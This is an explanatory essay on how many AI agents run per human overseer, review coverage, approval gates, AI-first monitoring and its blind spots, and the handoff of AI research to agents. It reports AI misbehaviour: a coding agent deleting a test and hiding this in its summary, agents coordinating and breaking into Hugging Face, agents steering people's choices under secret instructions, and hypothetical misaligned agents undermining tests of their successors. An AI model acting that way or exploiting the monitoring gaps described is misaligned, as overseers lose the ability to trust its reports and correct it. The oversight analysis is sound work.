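# How many AI agents run for each person who could oversee them

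## Three ways to compare running agents with the people overseeing them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools to take actions, such as editing files, running commands, searching the web or sending messages. Many programmers began using agents in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 leading AI developers had tens of thousands running at any given moment. Running another agent takes only more computing power, but people who understand the work well enough to check it are scarcer and can't work continuously. Observers disagree about whether human oversight can last. Some think people are already losing track of what agents do, while others think people can stay in charge if AI reads everything first and passes them the few cases that matter. Both sides cite ratios of agents to people, but they don't always mean the same ratio.

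*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of a process as the extent to which someone understands it and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written output for errors. Understanding and control both take people's time. The paper is about AI research and development, but its definition also fits other work.

### One coding task

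*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which a user had an agent update a project's integration tests, which check whether the parts of a piece of software work together. The agent changed the code until it compiled, then wrote a cheerful summary with a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted". The summary didn't mention that the agent had deleted one test it had failed to convert, although the agent's written reasoning mentioned the deletion just before the summary.

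That story illustrates most of the vocabulary. An instance is one running copy of a model, and many can run at once. This instance was an agent because it used tools to work on the project's files. An action is any step that affects something outside the agent, such as a command or an edit, and the deletion was one of many. The transcript, sometimes called a "trajectory", is the full record of the agent's work on the task, from the user's request through the reasoning and actions to the closing message. A person can find the missing test by reading the transcript, but probably not by reading only the summary. A reviewer-hour is an hour that a person spends on this sort of examination.

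Transcripts vary greatly in content and even more in length. Even a coding agent's transcripts don't always record programming. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorted its coding agent's sessions by purpose, 17% were for operating software, 14% for planning or exploring, and 13% for producing analysis or prose. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation of one hacking incident that had to cover about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about 52 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens.

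Nothing in the story suggests that the agent would have resisted correction. It would very likely have tried to put the test back if told to. Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. A good deal of hope rests on that property, but even a corrigible agent will continue making a mistake until someone notices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains why mistakes are hard to notice without much effort. They can be serious or irreversible, and checking the finished output does not reliably catch them. Testing before release cannot cover every case either, because developers build agents to be flexible and nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions they might take. People therefore have to examine what agents do while they are in use, so the number of agents per person matters.

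### Heads, hours and reading

The simplest ratio, agents per person, divides the number of agents running at one moment by the number of people responsible for them. Even this is hard to measure, because agents start other agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) notes that an agent may delegate dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. A user who believes she is running one agent may be running thirty, so surveying users can give a different number from counting processes on the company's servers. The ratio also depends on whether "people responsible" means the whole staff or only those with time set aside for checking.

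Agent workdays per human workday is a ratio of time. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent produced in it. An agent that runs continuously completes 21 workdays a week, compared with a person's five, so one such agent per person gives a ratio of 4.2. A ratio of six could mean six agents per employee running only during office hours, or fewer than two per employee running continuously. The ratio also depends on whether waiting time is counted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that agents waiting for a human's input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic. For those sessions, a count that includes the waiting is five times as high as one that leaves it out.

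Review coverage is the share of actions or transcripts that a person examines. It can be tiny even at a company where the other two ratios look unremarkable, and Anthropic is the clearest case. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026, according to a count that Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) quote in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. The count comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes the oversight of agents' actions as one of three things the public should be able to track. Anthropic has more than 3,500 staff, so that is eight or nine agents per employee, and more per researcher or engineer. The ratio of hours is lower. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August there were six hours of interactive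 agent work for every hour worked by employees. OpenAI's research organisation has reported a similar ratio of 5.7 agent workdays per human workday. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's safety reviewers read about 50 transcripts a week out of 50 to 100 million on its most-used internal platform, which is at most one in a million.

Nine agents per employee and one transcript in a million are both figures for the same company in the same season. The first sounds like a manager with a fairly large team and the second like no supervision at all, so someone who hears only one of them will get a badly skewed picture.

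### Working out coverage

The ratios come apart because a count of agents leaves out how much each agent produces and how slowly people read. Coverage takes in both:

coverage = (reviewers × hours each × items examined per hour) / (agents × items each produces)

The top and the bottom have to refer to the same period, and the items have to be the same kind of thing.

Suppose a company has 10 reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week reading transcripts, at four an hour. Together they read 1,200 a week. The company keeps 1,000 agents running at all times, starting a new one whenever one finishes its task. Each of these 1,000 slots produces 200 transcripts a week (about one every 50 minutes, day and night), for a total of 200,000. Coverage is therefore 1,200 / 200,000, or 0.6%.

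If this company employs 500 people, it has two agents per person, which wouldn't alarm anyone, but it has 100 agents per reviewer. One reviewer reads 120 transcripts a week and one agent produces 200, so even a reviewer for every agent would cover only 60% of transcripts. Reading everything would take about 1,667 reviewers, which is more than the number of agents. Coverage is the number of transcripts one reviewer reads divided by the number one agent produces, divided again by the number of agents per reviewer. Here that is 0.6 divided by 100, or 0.6%. If the number of agents grew tenfold with the same ten reviewers, coverage would fall to 0.06%.

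Reading speed is the least certain number in the formula. Four transcripts an hour may be reasonable for a short job like the converted tests, but if each transcript were a million tokens long, the same ten people together would finish five or six a week. The agents would presumably produce fewer transcripts of that length, so coverage would not fall quite as much. Coverage also depends on whether the company counts transcripts or actions. If every transcript contains 50 actions and the agent has to ask a person's permission for one of them, people have looked at something in 100% of the transcripts and at 2% of the actions, and the company could truthfully report either figure.

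The hours reviewers could give may also differ from the hours they do give. Chan and colleagues distinguish oversight capacity, the ability to understand and control the process, from the oversight an organisation achieves, which may be lower because of cost or negligence. They define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. The formula gives an upper limit if the numerator is available hours, and the actual figure if it is recorded hours. They suggest that AI companies use time-tracking software to record how researchers divide their time, including time spent on oversight. These records would supply a measured value for the term in the formula that is most often guessed.

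*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats review capacity as a budget. An organisation sets a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and period. When the load exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The framework would also let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for the rest. This is sensible enough, but removing low-risk actions from the denominator raises coverage even if nobody reads another transcript. The same system could have 90% coverage of high-risk actions and far below 1% coverage of all actions. Readers need to know which figure they are given and who decided what counted as high-risk.

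### Before, during and after

When a person looks matters as well as how much. In the coding task, someone could have stepped in at three points.

The agent could have been required to ask before deleting anything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes this approval gate as the usual safety measure across agent frameworks. The system classifies each action the agent proposes and pauses the risky ones, such as deploying software, deleting files, pushing code to a project's main branch or reading a password or other secret, until a person approves or rejects them. Approval is the only kind of review that prevents the harm. It takes a lot of the reviewer's attention, which the paper asks designers to treat as a finite budget. The reviewer also has to respond quickly because the agent sits idle until the answer arrives, so for approvals "the same period" in the formula is minutes or hours.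 A team with ample capacity over a week can still face a long queue on Tuesday afternoon, which is why *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking how long requests have been waiting for approval.

The user could instead have watched the agent work, seen the test disappear and told the agent to restore it. Writers on oversight call a person "in the loop" when they intervene inside the decision itself, and "on the loop" when they monitor and step in if needed (*ProofAgent Harness*, 2026). Watching lets the agent carry on without stopping for permission, so this kind of oversight depends on how quickly the watcher reacts. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which automated monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. The run ended 2.5 hours later, so the agent still had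 hours in which it could act despite the quick response.

Finally, someone could read the transcript after the work is over. This can wait until the reviewer has time, and one person can sample the work of many agents. Anthropic says its human safety reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript. That is soon enough to restore a deleted test from the project's history or to revoke a permission from agents that have misused it, but far too late to stop an email from being sent. Two organisations could both report 1% coverage and have very different protection if one approves the most dangerous 1% of actions beforehand and the other reads 1% of its transcripts the following week.

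### Users and dedicated reviewers

The user was best placed to catch the missing test. Users oversee their own agents all day, though they usually don't call it that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review while Claude writes most of the code. A user knows what she asked for and can often tell at a glance that a result is wrong. But she wants the job finished, and she sees the summary first. Because a deleted test cannot fail, she may see no sign of a problem.

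A dedicated safety reviewer, by contrast, checks whether any agent, for any user in the organisation, did something it should not have done. The reviewer did not set the tasks and may know little about the projects. Reviewers read transcripts because such conduct shows up there, but they have time to read very few of them.

Users and reviewers can each miss what the other would catch, so their coverage needs separate figures, and only the reviewers' figure is fairly well known. Users' checking leaves few records. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of developers working with software agents, notes that most discussion of oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial verification tasks, and that research has only begun to look at how users oversee AI in real settings. The one hint of scale comes from Wilmers and colleagues, who estimate that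 even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read all their agents' output. That load is heavy but conceivable, so the share of output users could read is far above one in a million.

Pistillo and colleagues state in the body of their report that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches "dedicated human safety review". In their opening summary, they omit that qualification and write that human personnel review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. The evidence they cite supports the narrower wording. The 0.01% figure excludes review by engineers who read their agents' changes before accepting them, although this is also human review of agent activity.

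## The view that people are losing sight of what agents do

The figure of less than 0.01% is part of a larger argument by Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They see the shortage of human review as one stage in a process they call handoff, in which AI companies are passing all of AI research and development to their own agents, one function at a time. Handoff will be complete when agents develop their successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work. Pistillo and colleagues say the companies expect to reach that point in 2027 or 2028.

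### Work, then review, then decisions

AI already does most of the work, including writing research code, preparing training data and supplying the reward signal, the score from which a model learns during training. In November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. AI is now taking over review too, and people see only a few cases, usually after AI has made a first pass. People hand over decisions last. Some of these set direction, such as which questions to study and which experiments to run. Others authorise starting an expensive training run, releasing a model or loosening the oversight of agents.

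People still make most of the decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and in one recent project agents designed every experiment while people only set the direction. On Anthropic's scale, though, leading means finishing most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. Anthropic found that Claude did not operate with full autonomy in any kind of work it measured. Pistillo and colleagues write that the consequential go/no-go decisions remain with people, but they overreach in their opening summary, where they take the 26% to mean that safety assessments and deployment decisions are increasingly passing to agents.

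### Why the human steps become bottlenecks

Pistillo and colleagues expect the boundary to keep moving because of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the other parts allow. If a share p of the original time goes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours: 80 of work, 15 of review and 5 of decisions. Agents can do each part 20 times as fast, and the company hands the parts over to them in that order.

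| Who does what | Hours per project | Speed-up | Projects in 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 80 + 15 + 5 = 100 | 1 | 20 |
| Agents do the work | 4 + 15 + 5 = 24 | 4.2 | 83 |
| Agents also review | 4 + 0.75 + 5 = 9.75 | 10.3 | 205 |
| Agents also decide | 4 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 5 | 20 | 400 |

Handing over the decisions saves fewer than five hours per project, compared with 76 for handing over the work, but it adds 195 projects, compared with 63. Once agents do the work, people account for 20 of the remaining 24 hours, so each human hour the company removes makes a large difference. Anthropic's sessions closely resemble the second row, since they spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person.

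The faster agents work, the more output a company loses by keeping human steps. If agents were 100 times as fast as people, full handoff would cut a project to one hour. A company that kept people only for the five hours of decisions would need almost six hours, so it would give up five-sixths of its possible output. It would lose that output in a race where, as Anthropic has written, an early advantage could compound into a durable lead.

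The example leaves out that real teams run several projects at once, and that a user can start another agent while one waits for an answer. Idle agents therefore reduce output less than the table implies, although people's hours would still limit how many projects they could handle. The table also assumes that agents review and decide as well as people. If half the projects that agents chose were worthless, the last row would yield 200 useful projects, slightly fewer than if the company's people kept making the decisions.

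Amdahl's law explains why a company would want to remove the human steps, but the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks it mostly can't. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people to do the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential. He points to software teams in which AI already writes nearly all the code, which ship somewhat faster but still need engineers. He argues that a human bottleneck will remain, and that this is good because it gives people points at which to exercise control.

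Some of the work between tasks has already proved easier to automate than experts thought. Mollick (2026), who teaches managers, recalls in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people to manage agents by deciding how to divide the work and organise the group. He assumed people would need time to figure out how to do this, but concedes that within about a year AI had learned to organise the work too. It's hard to say how much else will be automated this way. Narayanan at least agrees with Pistillo and colleagues that a closed loop, in which AI builds its successors with nobody involved, could cause people to lose control. He considers such a loop a better target for regulation than thresholds of computing power.

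### What people stop seeing

Handing work to AI agents weakens oversight well before the loop closes. Pistillo and colleagues describe three ways this happens. The most familiar is filtering, in which people read only a small selection of what agents do, usually chosen by AI. They may judge those cases very well and still have no independent view of the rest.

The volume and speed of agents' work make the problem worse. A reviewer who receives more than she can read may approve it anyway, or she may give the reviewing to another agent, which is another case of handoff. Anthropic has admitted that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A company under this pressure can spend less time on each item to keep up the numerator in the coverage formula, and the ratio will look no worse.

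The last of the three is about what agents are asked to do. A person who reads the transcript of a coding task can see that a test is missing because she knows what the task was. When agents set research priorities, a reviewer may have no such instruction to compare their actions with. People may then lose track of what goals the agents are pursuing, why, and how. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an agent that approves safety experiments that waste resources. Every action in the transcripts could look competent, and a reviewer would have to know the field well to see that the experiments were not worth running. Reading more transcripts wouldn't help much, so this is probably the most worrying of the three for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by hiring more people.

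The most serious part of the argument also assumes that agents may not pursue the goals their developers intend. Nobody yet knows how to train models that reliably pursue those goals, and Pistillo and colleagues fear that a company will unknowingly hand its research to agents with other goals. Such agents could influence how their successors learn and interfere with the tests meant to catch them, so that each generation inherits the fault and is more capable than the last. Anthropic has likewise acknowledged that AI able to build its own successor might raise the risk of people losing control. Someone who thinks this unlikely can still accept the rest of the argument, since filtering, volume and abstraction would also hide the mistakes of agents that pursue the intended goals.

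### Overseers out of practice

Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Samir Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They mean that using the kind of agents companies now build wears down the abilities people need to oversee them.

Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, before AI agents existed. Her "irony of automation" was that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, though the operator must still step in when something rare and difficult goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think agents make this worse because the user wants her task finished but must also approve actions, judge whether they are safe and foresee what they might lead to. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they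 approve. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan as an account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Someone relying on that last assumption would have approved the project with the deleted test.

The damage may grow over months. People who delegate a task look for evidence and weigh alternatives less often, and beginners may never learn the skill to take over. Companies may then make the problem worse when they train the next model. If they treat a user's approval as a sign of success, tired users who approve quickly reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later models produce more of both, which makes careless approval even easier.

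Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call this loop a potential one, which seems right. The links are plausible and research supports several of them separately, but nobody has shown the whole loop operating in a deployed agent. Much of the evidence on skills comes from chatbots, older kinds of automation and users' own accounts. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, but that is a different task from supervising agents. One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts while the user tries to keep up with a plan in progress. That difference will make adapting harder, but how far people will manage it remains an open question.

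If this view is even partly right, ratios of agents to people understate the problem. An item counts toward coverage once a person has looked at it, however poor the review, so a company's coverage could stay the same for two years while its reviewers got steadily worse.

### What the remedies would cost

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to draw up a standard under which AI companies would have to report how far they have handed work off to agents. Companies would test reviewers with planted flaws and time their responses. They would also state how autonomously agents work on each type of task and identify any line of research in which agents lead every task. An average can hide such a line, because people may be involved in most work but absent from one important programme. Companies would also report how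 much computing power agents can spend on experiments without asking, which decisions they reserve for people, and any case in which an agent made one of those decisions anyway.

Disclosure doesn't require any agent to stop, and rivals gain little by refusing it. But because the agents keep running, it doesn't give anyone more time to read transcripts. It helps only if the figures are true and somebody acts on them. Anthropic already publishes some figures voluntarily and plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Experience with outside access has been mixed so far. The research organisation METR carried out what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment to date, but the published version left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on computing power for safety work was dropped midway. Apollo has since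 complained that OpenAI narrowed its access during a four-month safety pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo does this kind of testing and would presumably get more of it under the standard it proposes, but its complaint illustrates why voluntary access may not be enough.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would redesign agents and workplaces around the overseer. A user might have to write down her own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review a finished unit of work as a whole instead of approving many small steps. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and drop targets that reward volume of output. They would also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it, which would often exclude the user, even though the user knows the task best.

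These measures use up some of the time that agents save. In the example above, suppose more careful review takes 30 hours instead of 15. The extra 15 hours would lengthen a project done entirely by people by 15%, from 100 hours to 115, but they lengthen a project done with agents by 63%, from 24 hours to 39. A company under competitive pressure will notice the difference, and its staff may dislike the measures too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite early evidence that users like systems less when the systems discourage overreliance. They also concede that checking whether reviewers are paying attention is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance.

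In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) makes a much blunter proposal, that governments outlaw large swarms of agents. He has co-authored a book on agents and favours them in small numbers. He thinks people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" and that beyond this no person or group could follow everything, but he cites no study for the number. His examples are more convincing than his threshold. In one, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. They found a way to communicate and exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face.

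OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Davenport himself acknowledges this success, and it is the clearest example of what a ban would rule out. The agents ran for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues calculate would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Nine agents running day and night would need about 11 years to work the same number of hours. A computer verified the proof, so nobody had to read the tokens to know that the answer was right. But the proof didn't show how the agents had found it, and OpenAI said it could not rule out that they had accessed the data of a researcher who was close to a solution. Davenport's worry therefore still applies, even if banning the whole project seems an excessive way to settle it.

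It would also be hard to define what the law forbids. A limit of nine agents per employee would barely affect Anthropic, which already has about that many. A limit on agents that work together would not have covered the 1,200, since nobody had meant them to work together. Criminals would ignore either limit, and Davenport notes that hackers already direct swarms of agents to investigate targets and write malware.

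The reviewer budgets in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, tie the number of agents to the number of reviewers available, without setting one limit for everyone. The company in the previous section has 1,000 agents that produce 200,000 transcripts a week, and ten reviewers who together read 1,200 of them. If it decided to read 5%, those reviewers could support only 24,000 transcripts, or 120 agents. It would have to pause the other 880 or employ 84 reviewers in total. This is a severe cut, but the company could choose which agents to pause and could restart them by hiring more reviewers, which a ban on swarms would not allow. The institute also advises keeping some decisions for people so that they stay in practice, which partly addresses the worry that their skills will fade.

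A company that sets its own budget can also raise it. It can decide that reviewers should read eight transcripts an hour instead of four, or reclassify actions as low-risk so that nobody needs to see them. It has good reason to do so if a rival runs all 1,000 agents while it runs 120. The Gradient Institute acknowledges that fully automated arrangements may outcompete those that keep people involved, because they are faster and more efficient. Budgets would therefore probably have to bind every company in the market, and companies abroad might still escape them. To enforce the budgets, a regulator would need to know when a company's reviewers had fallen behind. The review delays that Pistillo and colleagues want reported would be one of the few outward signs of this.

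## The view that people can oversee by exception while AI reviews first

Reviewer budgets count only what people read, so they tie the number of agents to people's reading time. OpenAI and Anthropic instead use oversight by exception for the agents they run internally. AI examines nearly all of the activity, and people see the few cases it selects. Supporters think that an hour of a person's time does far more good on a suspicious case than on a random one, and that only AI can find the suspicious cases among tens of millions of transcripts.

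### How a case reaches a person

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response. A light check covers everything the monitored models write, and worrying cases go on to layers that use more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the end of the process, in which the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

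OpenAI's rule about pausing is a strength because it requires a team that can't decide to stop the agent. At an approval gate, a tired reviewer's easiest response is to click "Approve" and let the agent continue. In the incident where a person began reviewing within minutes but the run lasted another 2.5 hours, such a rule would have ended the run about two hours sooner.

Anthropic runs one automated check before agents act and another afterwards, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. The second check flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people.

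A single automated check would leave people with too much to read. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a 1% false-alarm rate for a check that Anthropic runs on customers' conversations. At that rate, 50 million harmless transcripts a week would produce 500,000 false alarms. If each reviewer read 120 a week, Anthropic would need about 4,200 reviewers, which is close to its entire staff. Adding automated stages reduces the number of transcripts people must read, but each stage can also miss real problems. If four stages each passed on 90% of real problems, and their errors were unrelated, only 66% would reach a person.

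### The decisions people keep

Supporters of oversight by exception expect people to decide what the work is for and what happens to the results, not to follow every edit. OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its staff still choose what to research, which ideas and findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its researchers' coding agents write. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions but, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, has not said which ones.

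OpenAI has shown that its people can halt work on AI models. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. It then restricted work on Astra, a model with potentially dangerous hacking abilities, and computing power for Astra-class training fell by a further 59% in a week. But researchers used most of the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. People had controlled which models ran, but the total activity that needed watching hardly changed.

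Leaving a decision to a person also doesn't guarantee that they make it independently. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial published by Anthropic in which people worked with AI agents that had secret instructions to favour one option. People chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, but the result raises doubts about relying on human approval at the end of a process that AI has otherwise run.

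### Attention as a budget

*Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that sending more cases to people can be less safe. It compares two imaginary guards for the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the routine referrals have used up the second reviewer's attention and she is approving out of habit, so she may miss a dangerous action that comes later.

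The paper models a reviewer who makes no mistakes on her first C cases and then gets steadily worse. For any later case, number n in her queue,

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never below 0.2

If C is 50, she is certain to catch a dangerous action that comes 50th, but has an 80% chance of catching one that comes 60th and a 20% chance of catching one that comes 90th or later.

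Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. An automated guard ranks the actions by risk and refers the highest-ranked ones to a human reviewer. It ranks well but imperfectly, so it has to refer 500 to include all ten. The dangerous actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue.

| Actions referred per day | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching each | Dangerous actions caught |
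|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| 50 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| 100 | 9 | 76% | 6.8 |
| 500 | 10 | 31% | 3.1 |

With 500 referrals, every dangerous action reaches the reviewer, but she stops only about three, fewer than with five referrals. Five is also too few, because she could have read another 45 just as carefully. The argument therefore supports sending reviewers as many cases as they can read carefully, rather than as few as possible. At four transcripts an hour, the 50 that people read each week at Anthropic would take about 12 hours. The hardest cases probably take much longer than 15 minutes each, but fatigue alone seems unlikely to explain why people read so few.

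The result also depends on the order of the queue. If the reviewer could start with the riskiest cases, she would read the top 50 while fresh and catch almost nine of the ten dangerous actions, even with 500 referrals. The extra cases would do harm only if she rushed from the start to finish them all. The argument is therefore strongest for approval gates, where requests arrive at any time and an agent waits for each answer. It is weaker for transcripts that people read afterwards, because they can sort them by risk first.

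The paper's simulation used 125 actions that its author chose for their difficulty, and 83 of them needed a person's approval or an outright block. He weighted letting through an action that should be blocked 50 times as heavily as a needless referral. If the reviewer never tired, the best policy under this weighting was to refer almost everything. Once he added fatigue, with a capacity of 50 cases, the safest policy was to refer 72% of actions. That policy let through 22% of the dangerous actions, compared with 39% when the guard referred every action.

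The simulation is decent evidence that more referrals can make a system less safe, though nobody has fitted its assumed fatigue curve to real reviewers. It is much weaker evidence for having people review one transcript in a million. The safest guard in the simulation still sent people most of the actions, because most were dangerous and the guard couldn't reliably identify which. Ordinary work presumably contains far fewer dangerous actions, so the best referral rate there should be much lower, but the simulation doesn't show how much lower.

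### Why AI review can keep up

AI reviewers, like the agents they review, are running copies of models, so a company with enough computing power can double both on the same day. Recruiting and training twice as many human reviewers would take far longer.

AI models already produce far more transcripts than a person could read. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet during tests of their hacking skills. The search found four such tests, all built by the same outside partner. One person reading four transcripts an hour would have needed about 60,000 working years to read all 481 million.

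OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads. If the percentage holds as agents multiply, a company with enough capacity for 1,000 unmonitored agents could run about 833 monitored ones. The company in the earlier example would have a clear reason to prefer AI monitoring, because it had to pause 880 of its 1,000 agents so that its ten reviewers could read 5% of the transcripts.

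Some checks take much less compute. In a method that Zhang and colleagues describe, a model answers a customer and then assesses whether the conversation was harmful. It has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few extra tokens. They expect these assessments to get better as models improve. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and similarly hopes this will let its safeguards "scale with model capability".

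Better models don't necessarily make much better reviewers, though. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, replacing the guard's model with a stronger one reduced its error score only from 0.373 to 0.351. The test was small and its cases were deliberately hard, so newer models may gain more.

### When agents and reviewers miss the same things

The most serious objection to this view is that the AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the agents. An agent can correct mistakes that it recognises as it works, so the ones left at the end are mostly those it couldn't recognise. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes and fixes 90. A reviewer with different weaknesses might catch nine of the remaining ten, while another copy of the same model might catch none, even if it caught 90% of an ordinary sample of mistakes. The cheapest reviewer is the model that did the work, so making review cheaper tends to make it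 less independent. This matters less for the customer conversations that Zhang and colleagues studied, where the customer is usually the one under suspicion.

Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of shared blind spots. Evidence also suggests that some agents are becoming harder to review, so AI reviewers could improve and still fall further behind the agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release and tracks the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. OpenAI has conceded that "more capable systems can become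 harder to monitor".

The companies reply that they look for what their reviewers miss. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the monitoring. The audits are probably the best answer to the objection because they can reveal kinds of problems that nobody thought to simulate, but only if whoever carries them out doesn't miss the same things as the reviewers.

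OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also stresses that monitoring is one of several defences, alongside training models to behave as intended, confining them to closed environments and blocking harmful actions. If these defences fail for different reasons, a problem that the AI reviewer misses may still do no damage. This is a fair reply, but it means that much of the protection comes from the other defences rather than from oversight.

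### Gaps in coverage and an untested last stage

Claims that AI reviews nearly everything apply to less than they seem to. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors "most" of the settings in which its models work. Before August 2026, OpenAI focused on the workloads it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It has since extended monitoring substantially, making it compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol model, and for all use of Astra with tools. A high coverage figure can mislead because an unmonitored run produces no flags and so looks the same as a safe one.

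The human stage has been tested less than the automated ones. Apollo has planted failures in real agents' transcripts to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors would miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who receive the flags. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review or of the AI summaries that come before it. Such summaries can leave things out, as the coding agent's own summary left out the deleted test. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. The US airport security agency already tests its screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays to see how often they notice.

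A sudden increase in flags might also overwhelm the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 a week. They accept that a company could review flags faster in an emergency. Many of the flags might also have the same cause, and then people could stop the agents after reading a handful. It would be harder if the flags had many separate causes, because the reviewers would have to trust AI to decide which ones could wait.

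Both companies have responded to doubts about their claims by inviting outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo's complaint about narrowed access is a reason for caution, but outsiders with enough access could plant flaws and measure how many get past both the AI and the people, which would provide evidence where the companies' case most needs it.

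### The facts in dispute

Both sides accept that people cannot read everything agents produce and that AI will do most of the reviewing, but they disagree on several questions of fact.

It is uncertain how many agents there will be. AI review can grow with the number of agents, but the share of their work that people read will fall unless the number of reviewers grows too. How much people read now is also uncertain, because the published figures leave out most of the checking that users do. If users catch many of the problems, dedicated reviewers may need to read very little.

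It is also unclear how much one person can check well. The table above would look very different depending on whether a reviewer's attention begins to fail after ten cases or after 300. Longer tasks could help by giving people fewer requests and results to judge, but they could also make each transcript too long for anyone to follow.

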